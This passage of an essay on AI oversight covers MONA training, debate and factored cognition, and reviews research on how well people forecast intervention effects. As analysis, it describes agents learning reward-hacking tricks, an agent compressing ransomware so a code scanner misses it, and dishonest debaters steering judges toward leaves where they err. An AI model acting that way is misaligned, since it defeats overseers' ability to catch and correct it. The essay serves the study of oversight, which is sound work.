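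In the camera task, which takes place on a small grid, the researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the trick. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep agents from discovering the trick.

These tests are small, with language tasks that last two steps, and the researchers designed each environment so that the trick would be rewarded. They also made the overseer's job easy. On the grid, they computed approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so the overseer knew exactly how promising each position was. When they added random errors to the approval, the fully short-sighted agent behaved as intended less consistently. Letting it plan a few steps ahead often restored good performance without cheating, but planning too far ahead brought the cheating back.

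In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behavior, another estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. Heath's best agent never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. In the original researchers' released data, agents trained with perfect approval did the intended thing 99.9% of the time, while ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time.

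The zero is weak evidence. The best agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The classifier for cheating needs examples that somebody has already recognized as cheating, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize it. The pilot therefore leaves open whether approval from an imperfect overseer can be both safe and useful.

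### The forecast inside an approval

An overseer who approves a step because it "looks good" has to think it will lead to good outcomes. In MONA's proofs, approval equals the expected total reward that a particular policy would collect from the next state onwards, which makes approval a conditional forecast.

If the overseer's approval reflects the true prospects under the best possible policy, a MONA agent is proved to be as good as any agent can be. If approval reflects the true prospects under an expert's policy, the agent is proved to do at least as well as the expert. Neither proof covers an overseer who is wrong about the prospects.

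The clinic's overseer can approve "look up which patients have a mobile number" with little thought, but only because texting those patients seems worthwhile. When the step is "send the text at 6:40", the overseer has to judge what 600 people will do when they read it. So approving the campaign one step at a time still requires forecasting, as does imitative generalization when the prior is needed to choose between explanations of how patients behave.

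The best reply is that approval changes the consequences of a mistaken forecast. Suppose the overseer expects letters to raise uptake by four points and texts by two, and is right about texts, but letters would raise it by only one. The agent learns to send letters, and the clinic gets one point instead of two. This result is disappointing but not dangerous, because the agent gains nothing from effects of the letters that the overseer failed to foresee, and so has no reason to look for them.

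Farquhar and colleagues describe a more alarming case in which an agent with a computer learns to make money by sending ransomware. Its overseer never anticipated this but does scan outgoing code. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code wouldn't look more useful to the overseer than leaving it alone, so training gives the agent no incentive to do it, even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

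MONA also rules out good ideas that people can't appreciate in advance. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback, though others may be less willing to. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought too weak to need it. Ought observes that training a whole system on results will almost always improve any one measure of performance, and expects developers to face strong pressure to train that way.

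### When a wrong approval is dangerous

The reply depends on the overseer not learning from actual outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval for each summary on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led that model to use nationality, and the cheating came back, even though using these decisions seems a sensible way to improve the overseer's forecasts.

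They warn that prediction markets could cause the same problem. A trader who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would do well. The clinic therefore can't fix its overseer's poor foresight just by handing approval to the forecaster with the best Brier score. A good forecaster would foresee that the questionnaire would raise the January figure, and would approve it for that reason. Forecasting whether patients will be better off would avoid this, but such forecasts are much harder to score.

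The size of a step also matters. If the system submits the whole campaign as one step, the overseer has to judge all of it, and MONA offers no protection against tricks within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm by itself. But some actions can't be divided into smaller steps, such as Yudkowsky's example of releasing nanomachines, which would be a single step however carefully someone prepared it.

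Even small steps can do harm that the overseer misses. A MONA agent doesn't seek that harm, but it does seek approval, and an action can get more approval than it deserves when its harm is overlooked. For example, a system might try a thousand wordings for the text and learn to prefer the one its overseer rates highest. If the overseer thinks a frightening message will work well and doesn't realize that it will drive some patients away from the practice, training will favor frightening messages. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the overseer's errors in place of the forecaster's. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve single-step reward hacking, and suggest combining it with methods such as scalable oversight, which try to improve the overseer's judgment. Debate is one of those methods, so the accuracy of the judge's forecasts matters there too.

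An agent may also have aims that it didn't get from MONA training. For example, a model that developers have given a character might pursue a trick that MONA never rewarded. MONA removes one incentive to plan around the overseer, but others may remain.

Finally, losing usefulness is more serious when the task is itself a safety measure. If the clinic's reminders do nothing, some patients miss a vaccine they would have missed anyway. But Bowkis and colleagues worry about forecasting whether a company's next AI agent will be scheming. An overseer who wrongly believes that a certain honesty test is reliable will approve research that relies on it. The company could then release a dangerous agent, even though the system doing the research gains nothing from the mistake and may be trying to help.

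## How well people predict the effects of actions

A judge who is wrong about how patients will react to a text will side with the wrong debater or approve the wrong step. How much this matters depends on how often and by how much people misjudge the effects of actions. Researchers usually measure these errors by running an experiment, describing it to people who haven't seen the results, and asking them to predict what happened, which is much like asking them to predict the future.

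In some of these studies, people predicted effects well enough to be encouraging for the use of human judges to settle forecast leaves. In others, the forecasters would have been more accurate if they had predicted no effect.

### Pressing two keys for ten minutes

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, how hard people would work at a pointless task. Nearly 10,000 online workers had pressed "a" and "b" alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker got one of 18 schemes meant to motivate them, such as a bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores. The academics saw the average score under three of the schemes and predicted it for the other 15.

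As a group, they did very well. Their average forecast missed the true score by about 94 points per scheme, or 5%. The average forecasts correlated with the results at 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing would give about 0.

Individual experts did much worse, typically missing by 169 points, and 96% of them were less accurate than the group's average forecast. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts of five experts, the error fell to 114 points, and with twenty it fell to 99.

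These figures show how much of the error the experts shared. Part of each person's error is their own, and averaging N people shrinks that part by the square root of N. The rest is common to everyone, so averaging leaves it alone. Taking the shared part as 93 points, which is the group's error on this comparison, gives roughly

error² = 93² + (169² − 93²) / N

This predicts an error of 112 points for five experts and 98 for twenty, very close to what DellaVigna and Pope found. A thousand such experts would still miss by about 93 points. This remaining error is systematic, and a model trained to imitate these judges would learn it, though in this task it was small enough to be acceptable.

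Credentials did not predict accuracy. Full professors did no better than assistant professors, and experts who had published on a particular motivator did no better at predicting its effect. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do best. A forecaster's accuracy on one scheme was a much better predictor of their accuracy on the others. DellaVigna and Pope used such results, along with signs of effort and confidence, to pick out the most promising fifth of the students, who beat the experts by 15%. Developers choosing judges would therefore probably get better rulings by testing the candidates and giving less weight to their CVs.

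People were also better at ranking the schemes than at predicting scores. Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors than the experts but ranked the schemes just as well. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the online workers' forecasts, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the experts. A ranking is enough for a clinic choosing between texts and letters, but one deciding whether to send anything needs some idea of the size of the effect.

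The academics knew three results from the same task, an advantage that judges often lack. The clinic's judge would have a similar advantage if the practice had already tested three reminder campaigns on its own patients.

### Free rides to the pharmacy

Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, studied a plan much more like the clinic's. They worked with a pharmacy chain to test eight sets of texts on 3.66 million American patients who were due a COVID-19 booster. Seven were reminders with different wording, and the eighth added a free Lyft ride to and from the pharmacy. Among patients who got no text, 5.09% had the booster within 30 days.

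The researchers then showed the texts to 199 members of the public and 163 behavioral scientists with PhDs, told them the vaccination rate without texts, and asked them to predict the rate with each text. The table gives the increases they expected, in percentage points.

| | Public's forecast | Scientists' forecast | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only (average of seven) | 12.2 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
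| Reminder and free ride | 20.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |

Both groups were confident that the free ride would work best, but it added nothing. The scientists' typical forecasts were two to seven times too high, and the public's were six to 21 times too high. A forecast of no effect for every text would have been off by about one point each time, while the scientists were off by more than two points on the reminders and more than five on the ride.

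A forecast of no effect would still have been a bad basis for a decision. The texts increased vaccinations by about a fifth, and reminders are cheap, so a pharmacy that believed the scientists would have been right to send them, though it would also have wasted money on rides. The White House had already arranged free rides with Uber and Lyft in 2021 without evaluating whether they helped.

Milkman and colleagues suggest why the scientists were optimistic about reminders. Earlier trials had found gains of up to four percentage points, but in populations where more than a tenth of people were getting vaccinated anyway. The scientists may have expected the same gains in a population where only a twentieth were. If so, they knew relevant evidence but misjudged how well it applied to a new case. This is a problem for the optimistic view of debate, in which the judge must often decide last whether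 an old trial applies to new patients.

The study is less informative about how well people rank messages. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.24 for the scientists and −0.01 for the public, but with only eight messages, 0.24 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for the best and worst messages were also only a quarter of a point apart, which left little difference to predict. The shared mistake about free rides is much stronger evidence of poor judgment.

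An earlier study of flu-shot texts, the pharmacy test in which all 22 messages beat sending nothing, went differently. According to The Communication Initiative's *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*, 29.4% of patients who got no text were vaccinated, and the texts raised this by an average of two percentage points. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, reports that the public predicted the average increase about right and that their forecasts correlated with the results at 0.6. The scientists who had designed the messages underestimated the increase by about a quarter, and their forecasts did not correlate with the results. Neither group predicted that the best message would be one telling patients a flu shot was "waiting for you".

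Behavioral scientists greatly overrated reminders in one study and somewhat underrated them in another, so developers can't apply the same correction to every forecast. Dividing by three would fix a threefold overestimate, but it would have made the flu-shot forecasts worse because they were already too low. Developers would need to know in advance whether judges were overrating or underrating a reminder.

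### Fifty-four ways to get people to the gym

Even programs that experts design often show no clear benefit. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021), 30 scientists designed 54 four-week programs to encourage 61,293 members of an American fitness chain to exercise. Only 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly visits while they ran, and 8% had a measurable effect afterwards.

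A judge who said yes to every claim that a program would work might therefore have been wrong more than half the time. But some programs that seemed to fail may have had real effects. Collins points out that most programs had fewer than a thousand participants, only enough to reliably detect an increase of about 0.32 visits a week. The best program increased visits by 0.40 a week, so the study would have missed many smaller gains.

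In a study quoted in Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022), impartial forecasters failed to predict which programs would do best, and their predictions were "9.1 times too optimistic".

Collins accepts that the forecasters were too optimistic but thinks it is too early to conclude that they can't rank programs. Each program got 17 forecasts from the public, nine from public health academics and five from practitioners, and both the forecasts and the trial results were noisy. Each forecaster saw only three programs. Nobody, for example, compared a program that told members that many Americans exercise with one that told them few do. Research on social norms suggests that the first message should work better, because people tend to follow the majority. But the program with that message was the only one with a negative estimated effect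 in the trial, so forecasters who knew the research and had the chance to use it might have done worse.

The gap between 45% and 8% also matters for plans. "This will raise visits" and "this will still be raising visits in the spring" are different forecast leaves, but a judge can easily accept the second on evidence for the first.

### Which research idea will work

AI developers would often ask judges to forecast research results, typically whether one method will work better than another. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested researchers on this kind of question in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, removed the results, and asked which idea had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

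Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the five picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), slightly worse than chance. The best researchers from each topic together scored 60%, but they were chosen by their results on the same pairs, which inflates that figure.

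The researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. Averaging helped in the key-pressing study because most forecasters knew something, but these researchers had little knowledge to combine.

The sample is small, and Wen and colleagues chose a difficult set of pairs. A score of 22 out of 45 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 63%. The score still suggests that expert judges aren't highly reliable on questions like these, even in their own field.

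An AI system trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs did better than the human majority, picking the winner in 29 of the same 45 pairs. The system combined a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a tool that searches for relevant papers. Its lead of seven pairs could be luck, but it also scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, it scored 63.6%, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

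Wen and colleagues report that leading models not trained on past results did no better than guessing. That may slightly understate the models' ability, since the study counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it again when the two ideas swapped places. A model that guessed at random each time would score about 25% under that rule, and GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Still, training on past results made a large difference.

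The human researchers also tended to favor ideas with complicated mathematics, even when those ideas had lost. A dishonest debater could exploit this by adding equations to a weak proposal.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models to pick the better of two ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) gives five leading models the harder task of predicting the actual score after each of 288 ideas is tried. Predicting scores is closer to judging a plan, because the better of two ideas may still not be worth trying.

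*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. Human researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Experts first rated the written ideas. Then 43 other researchers each carried out one idea, spending an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote up the results. Other experts rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average effectiveness ratings, out of ten.

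| Source of idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness once carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 |

On average, the experts rated the human ideas about right and overrated the AI's by nearly two points. The AI's ideas scored more than a point higher than the human ones before being carried out, but lower afterwards. That final gap could be due to chance, but the steeper fall in the AI's ratings probably isn't. In most cases, an individual idea's rating beforehand was only weakly related to its rating afterwards.

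This is a bad sign for oversight, because judges would have to evaluate proposals from AI systems. A judge with an excellent record on human plans could still overrate AI ones. The later ratings are also opinions, though the experts who gave them had seen the results and the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is well behind today's systems, which may have better ideas but may also make bad ones sound more convincing.

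### When to trust intuition

People can predict how money will affect key-pressing but can't reliably say which research idea will win. Kahneman and Klein (2009) help explain the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Although they came from rival traditions, one known for documenting errors in human judgment and the other for studying professionals whose intuition works, they agreed that reliable intuition depends on two conditions. The environment has to contain regularities that make it predictable, and the person needs a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

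Kahneman and Klein consider medicine and firefighting fairly regular environments, but think stock prices and long-term politics have almost no patterns that people could learn. A regular environment can still be uncertain. A poker player, for example, can't know the next card but can learn which bets make money over many hands.

The second condition is a problem for the practice manager with ten years of reminder campaigns. Every January she sees how many patients had the vaccine, so she may have become good at predicting uptake. But she has never seen what uptake would have been without the texts that year. Reminders seem to have a fairly regular effect, since they raised vaccination in both pharmacy studies, but her job gives her no feedback on its size. Her experience therefore gives a judge some reason to trust her forecast that uptake will reach 52%, even if she can't explain it, but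 much less reason to trust her forecast that the texts will add two points.

According to Collins, the economists DellaVigna and Linos found that academics overestimated the effects of interventions in applied trials, while practitioners did not. Feedback might also explain this difference, since people who regularly see trial results have a chance to correct their expectations, and publishing papers doesn't necessarily give academics that chance.

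The two conditions suggest how far to trust human judgment on each kind of leaf in the clinic's plan.

| Kind of leaf | Are there regularities to learn? | Does the judge get feedback? | How well people are likely to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact on record | No need, the judge can look | At once | Very well |
| Calculation | Yes, fixed rules | At once | Very well |
| Forecast of a routine process | Usually, until conditions change | Quickly, for people who do the job | Fairly well with recent records, worse from outside |
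| Forecast of how people will respond | Some | Rarely, without a trial | Often right about direction, unreliable about size |
| Value judgment | No outcome to predict | None | Accuracy doesn't apply in the same way |

None of these studies tested forecasts about routine processes, so that entry is inferred from the two conditions. An outsider could get such forecasts wrong. Most of the English practices, for example, texted far fewer patients than they could have.

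People predict the direction of human responses much more reliably than the size. Forecasters expected reminders to help, and every reminder in both pharmacy studies did. Knowing the direction may be enough to decide whether to send a cheap text, but the decision on an expensive plan, or one with serious side effects, depends on how large the benefit is. Forecasters can also get the direction wrong, as they did when they expected a free ride to add to the effect of a reminder and it didn't.

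Some of the people developing debate take this weakness seriously. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving and Buhl, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. One is people's limited ability to reason about counterfactuals. A judge needs this ability to compare a world with the texts to a world without them. Another bottleneck is the difficulty of checking claims beyond the judge's expertise.

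### Forecasters with opponents

None of these studies tested people judging with the help of a debate, as debate's supporters propose. The forecasters mostly worked alone and quickly, spending about nine minutes on a pair of research ideas or 15 minutes on a whole survey about key-pressing. Nobody challenged them to defend their numbers. A capable Bob might have pointed out that a three-point rise was implausible because so few patients were getting boosters, but a capable Alice might also have made the free ride sound even more promising.

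Human judgment may look worse in these studies than it is, because people had already chosen most of the interventions. Behavioral scientists designed the gym programs and helped develop the booster texts, and they presumably left out ideas that looked bad. If so, forecasters had to rank the ideas that remained, which is harder than telling good ideas from terrible ones. The judge of a debate between two strong AI systems would probably face the same difficulty, because neither system would propose anything obviously bad.

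To test the judges directly, researchers could collect many interventions that somebody is about to test, with AI systems proposing at least half of them. Before each test, they would randomly assign judges to work alone, hear from one AI adviser, or hear two AI debaters argue. Each judge would predict the size of the effect and the chance that it is large enough to justify the cost. The researchers would compare these forecasts with two simple baselines, zero effect and the average effect in earlier trials of similar interventions.

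Several judges would have to forecast each result so that researchers could average their answers and measure the remaining error. If debate brought this shared error below that of both rules, for AI proposals as well as human ones, that would provide the evidence the optimistic view currently lacks. If the error stayed as large as in the booster study, that would count heavily against the optimistic view.

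The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing studies of research ideas. It takes about 200 independent pairs to distinguish a judge who picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time from one who is guessing, and Wen and colleagues used 45. At the 103 hours per idea in Si and colleagues' study, carrying out the 400 ideas in those 200 pairs would take about 41,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of one person's work. AI agents increasingly run machine-learning experiments from start to finish, which reduces the human work needed to test research ideas, but testing how patients respond would still take a whole flu season.

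## Whether splitting a forecast makes the whole more accurate

The behavioral scientists who expected free rides to boost vaccination had to guess the whole effect at once. They thought a ride would add about three percentage points to the effect of a reminder, but it added nothing. They might have been more careful if they had been asked smaller questions, such as what share of the patients who ignore a reminder do so because they can't get to the pharmacy, and what share of those would book a free ride. Anyone who answered 10% and 5% would have expected the ride to add at most half a percentage point.

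Debate and factored cognition both rely on gains in accuracy from splitting a question into smaller ones. But each smaller answer has its own error, and combining the answers also combines their errors, so the result can be less accurate than a single guess at the whole question.

### Guessing large numbers in pieces

Psychologists first tested splitting on numbers that people could have looked up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970, while the other worked through a split version of each problem. Splitting improved the estimates, especially where people knew little about the subject. The results also suggested that people should estimate the pieces and let a computer do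 the arithmetic.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found a narrower benefit. They reanalyzed that study and another from 1988, and found that splitting had greatly reduced the error on nine problems with large, unfamiliar answers but had made no overall difference on the other six. They then gave ten problems to 280 people and measured how many times too high or too low each estimate was. An error factor of 2 means the estimate was double or half the right answer.

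| Quantity | Correct answer | Error factor, direct guess | Error factor, split guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

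Splitting helped on five of the six problems with answers in the millions and hurt on three of the four with smaller answers, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

People have little feel for numbers in the millions. MacGregor and Armstrong mention a misprint in the 1975 study that turned 66.5 million cards sent to a radio station into 66.5 billion. Later papers repeated the figure, and nobody questioned it. Splitting usually lets people avoid such large numbers, but it introduced one in the question about Argentine immigrants. The split version used the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two. They also disagreed about each piece as much as about the answer.

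Splitting also got rid of enormous misses, but it didn't make answers more likely to be close to the truth. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the true value, and 11% were. People who split the problems expected 33%, and 9% were, so they were slightly less overconfident.

MacGregor's 2001 review of this research, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions or in unfamiliar units. It also warns that multiplying the pieces is risky when their errors tend to run in the same direction. For example, two pieces each 20% too high give a product 44% too high.

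The clinic's forecasts mostly involve modest numbers. Everyone knows that uptake will be around half, and a text probably has an effect of between zero and five points. These estimates are more like the number of presidents than the wheat harvest, so the experiments give little reason to expect splitting to help. Splitting may help more with estimating the chance of a rare disaster. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to misjudge very small numbers as badly as very large ones, but they did not test very small ones.

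Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum's *Decomposition by Causal Forces* gives some evidence that splitting helps, from 800 real forecasts of quantities such as car accidents and airline revenues. Opposing forces affect some of these quantities. More driving, for instance, raises the number of accidents while safer cars lower it, so it can help to forecast the two effects separately. Splitting cut the typical error by more than half for series that wholly or partly met the researchers' conditions for using it, and made little difference for the rest. But these were statistical projections from up to 56 years of data, which a judge considering a new plan doesn't have.

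### Averaging over possibilities

A probability can be split by asking what it would be in different circumstances. Suppose the clinic wants to know the chance that uptake will exceed 55%. The judge thinks there is a 40% chance that flu will be in the news this winter. If it is, the judge gives uptake a 70% chance of passing 55%, and otherwise a 30% chance. The overall chance is

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

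Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula for the random error in estimates like this and compared it with the error from asking directly. In the clinic example, either method can have the smaller error, depending on the numbers. Suppose every probability the judge gives has a typical random error of 10 points. The split estimate is then typically off by about 8 points, because it averages two judgments whose errors partly cancel. But if flu news mattered more, so that the chances were 90% with it and 10% without it, the split estimate would typically be off by about 11 points, because most of any mistake about how likely the news is would carry into the estimate.

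*Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) tested this kind of splitting on graduate business students, using 32 general knowledge questions. The students' split answers were more accurate than their unsplit ones, and more consistent when they retook the questionnaire, because combining several judgments reduces random error. But if a judge overestimates how well reminders work whether or not flu is in the news, both conditional estimates will be too high, and so will their average.

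### Listing the ways something could happen

Splitting can also create an error that wasn't there before. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support(A) / (support(A) + support(B))

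A more detailed description of the same event usually has more support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked. Support for "the passport will be late" might be low until someone mentions a postal strike, a rejected photograph and a backlog at the office. Judging each possibility separately and adding the results tends to raise the total further.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Their average answer was 58%. Other people estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The true figure was over 90%, so listing the causes made the estimate more accurate. But the same method also raised the estimate for unnatural causes, from 32% to 53%, which was further from the true figure of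 under 10%.

Experienced forecasters make this mistake too. In September 2022, Molly Hickman was asked whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might not be, such as dying, retiring or being deposed, gave each a small probability and calculated the chance that none would happen. She recounts in *How Not To Predict The Future* that this gave her 72% when the crowd's forecast was 94%, and Xi kept the post.

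If there are 33 independent ways to lose a job and each has a 1% chance of happening, the chance of keeping the job is 72%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of keeping it is 97%. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and someone can always think of another way to lose the job. A debater who wants the judge to reject the clinic's plan can therefore keep listing ways for it to fail. The other debater can list ways for it to succeed, and the judge might find both lists convincing. A consistency check would expose the contradiction but wouldn't show which list to trust.

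The choice of split can also matter more than the judgments that go into it. Hickman estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI using two splits. Joe Carlsmith's list of six conditions that all have to hold gave her 16.1%, and a colleague's split into motive, means and opportunity gave her 1.7%. She found both plausible. She recommends trying several splits, averaging them with more weight on the more sensible ones, and then trusting your intuition. That might be good advice for a forecaster, but in a debate the AI systems choose the split, and each argues for a particular answer.

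### Subquestions for language models

AI forecasters can split questions too, but telling them to do so doesn't seem to help by itself. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. It compared a plain request for a forecast with 37 versions that added an instruction. The table gives the estimated change in Brier score for five of these versions (negative is better).

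| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Split the question by time | −0.008 |
| Split the question into events | +0.007 |
| Make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from simpler quantities | +0.008 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Only the last of these changes had a statistically clear effect in the main analysis. In a simpler analysis, starting from past frequencies also helped, but the instructions to split still had no clear effect. Splitting into events moved the models' forecasts further from 50%, to an average of 17 points away compared with 13 for the plain request, but did not make them more accurate.

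In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models and tried longer instructions, including a set that superforecasters had written. These told the model to give its odds, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final answer. They made forecasts clearly worse, by 0.023. The instructions don't have the model estimate how likely the related statements are, or what the odds would be if they were false, so it can't average over the possibilities as the judge did with flu news.

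These models date from 2024 and are far behind today's. They also worked without looking anything up, so splitting a forecast could only rearrange the information they already had.

Bosse and colleagues had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 of their automatically generated questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion, and Gemini 3 Pro then used this work and the original research to forecast the main question. With the subquestions, Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions scored better 94.4% of the time, which is encouraging but a little short of the usual standard for ruling out luck.

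It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting. The forecaster with subquestions had more research to read, some of it two days newer. A fairer test would put the same extra effort into the main question without splitting it. Gemini 3 Pro also made an overall judgment after reading the answers to the subquestions, instead of combining them with a formula. That is closer to giving a judge a good briefing than to deciding a plan from its smallest claims.

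The improvement was in calibration. The part of the Brier score that measures calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happen from events that don't, and the part of the score that measures this fell from 0.091 to 0.083. A clinic choosing between texts and letters needs forecasts that can make this separation.

Bosse and colleagues also noticed that large institutions almost never carry out an announced plan within three months of announcing it. A forecaster who split the question into drafting, approval and publication might find every step likely and conclude that the institution would act in time. Counting how often institutions had met that deadline after earlier announcements would give the right answer without any splitting.

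### Multiplying the steps of a plan

Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps explicitly is still useful because, as Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argue in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, people overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of success, the whole plan may feel nearly certain, but the product is 0.95 to the power ten, or about 60%. For the earlier plan with ten 90% steps, it is 35%.

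These products assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, ten correct probabilities can still leave the plan's chance of success very uncertain. In every row of this table, each of the ten steps has exactly a 95% chance of success.

| How failures go together | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No two steps ever fail in the same attempt | 50% |
| Each step fails independently | 60% |
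| A 2% chance of one event that stops every step, with other failures independent | 72% |
| A 4% chance of such an event | 86% |
| Either every step fails or none does | 95% |

If each of the ten deliveries has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. A port strike could delay all of them, just as a staff shortage in September might stop every step of the clinic's plan.

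The judge can estimate the probability that the first step succeeds, then that the second does assuming the first has, then that the third does assuming both have, and so on. The product of these probabilities is exactly the chance that the whole plan succeeds, even if the steps are not independent.

In the row with a 4% chance of a staff shortage, for example, the first step has a 95% chance of success. If it succeeds, there is no shortage, so each later step has a chance of just under 99%. Multiplying these ten numbers gives 86%, as it should. In the row where no two steps fail together, the chance of each step succeeding, given that all earlier steps did, falls from 95% for the first step to 91% for the last, and the product is 50%.

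Conditional probabilities are harder to judge in isolation. A judge can look up how often texts arrive, but it is much harder to say how often they arrive when the staff have exported the right list, the software has worked and the vaccine has been delivered on time. Records usually count these things separately, so the judge has to work out why each might have failed and whether the same cause could affect the texts. In factored cognition, the person who gets this question sees little of the plan and may simply answer 95%. If everyone does that, the combined estimate is 60% when the true probability is 86%. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to estimate the dependence himself, which for a plan is another forecast.

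Even when judges estimate the right conditional chances, small errors add up, as they did when Alice claimed 93% for each 90% step. Random errors add up more slowly than errors in the same direction. Suppose each of the ten conditional chances is 95%, which makes their product 60%. If the judges' errors are random and typically 3 points, the product will typically be off by about 6 points. If every estimate is 3 points too high, the product will be 82%, which is 22 points too high.

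As a rough test, then, splitting such a plan is worthwhile only if judges are about twice as accurate on each step as they would be on the whole plan, assuming their errors are small and random. They have to be more than six times as accurate if the errors are small but all in the same direction. Errors in the same direction are a realistic possibility, since the free-ride study found that large numbers of people can make the same mistake about an intervention, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about research papers that all rest on one mistaken theory.

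*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an experiment in which Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The arguments were about questions with known answers, which should be easier to judge than forecasts.

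### When a debater can choose the leaf

So far, nobody has been trying to exploit the judge. Suppose a plan splits into 1,000 leaves and judges are wrong about ten of them. A debate that followed a random path to a single leaf would have a 1% chance of reaching one of those errors. But debaters choose the path, and one who knows where judges go wrong can steer the debate there every time.

A dishonest Bob can attack a sound plan at a leaf that judges wrongly reject, and a dishonest Alice can split a bad plan so that its weakest point becomes a claim they wrongly accept. For instance, she could propose texts with free taxi rides and attribute most of the predicted benefit to the rides. Bob could say that the rides won't help, but most judges would probably disagree, and he may be unable to split the claim any further.

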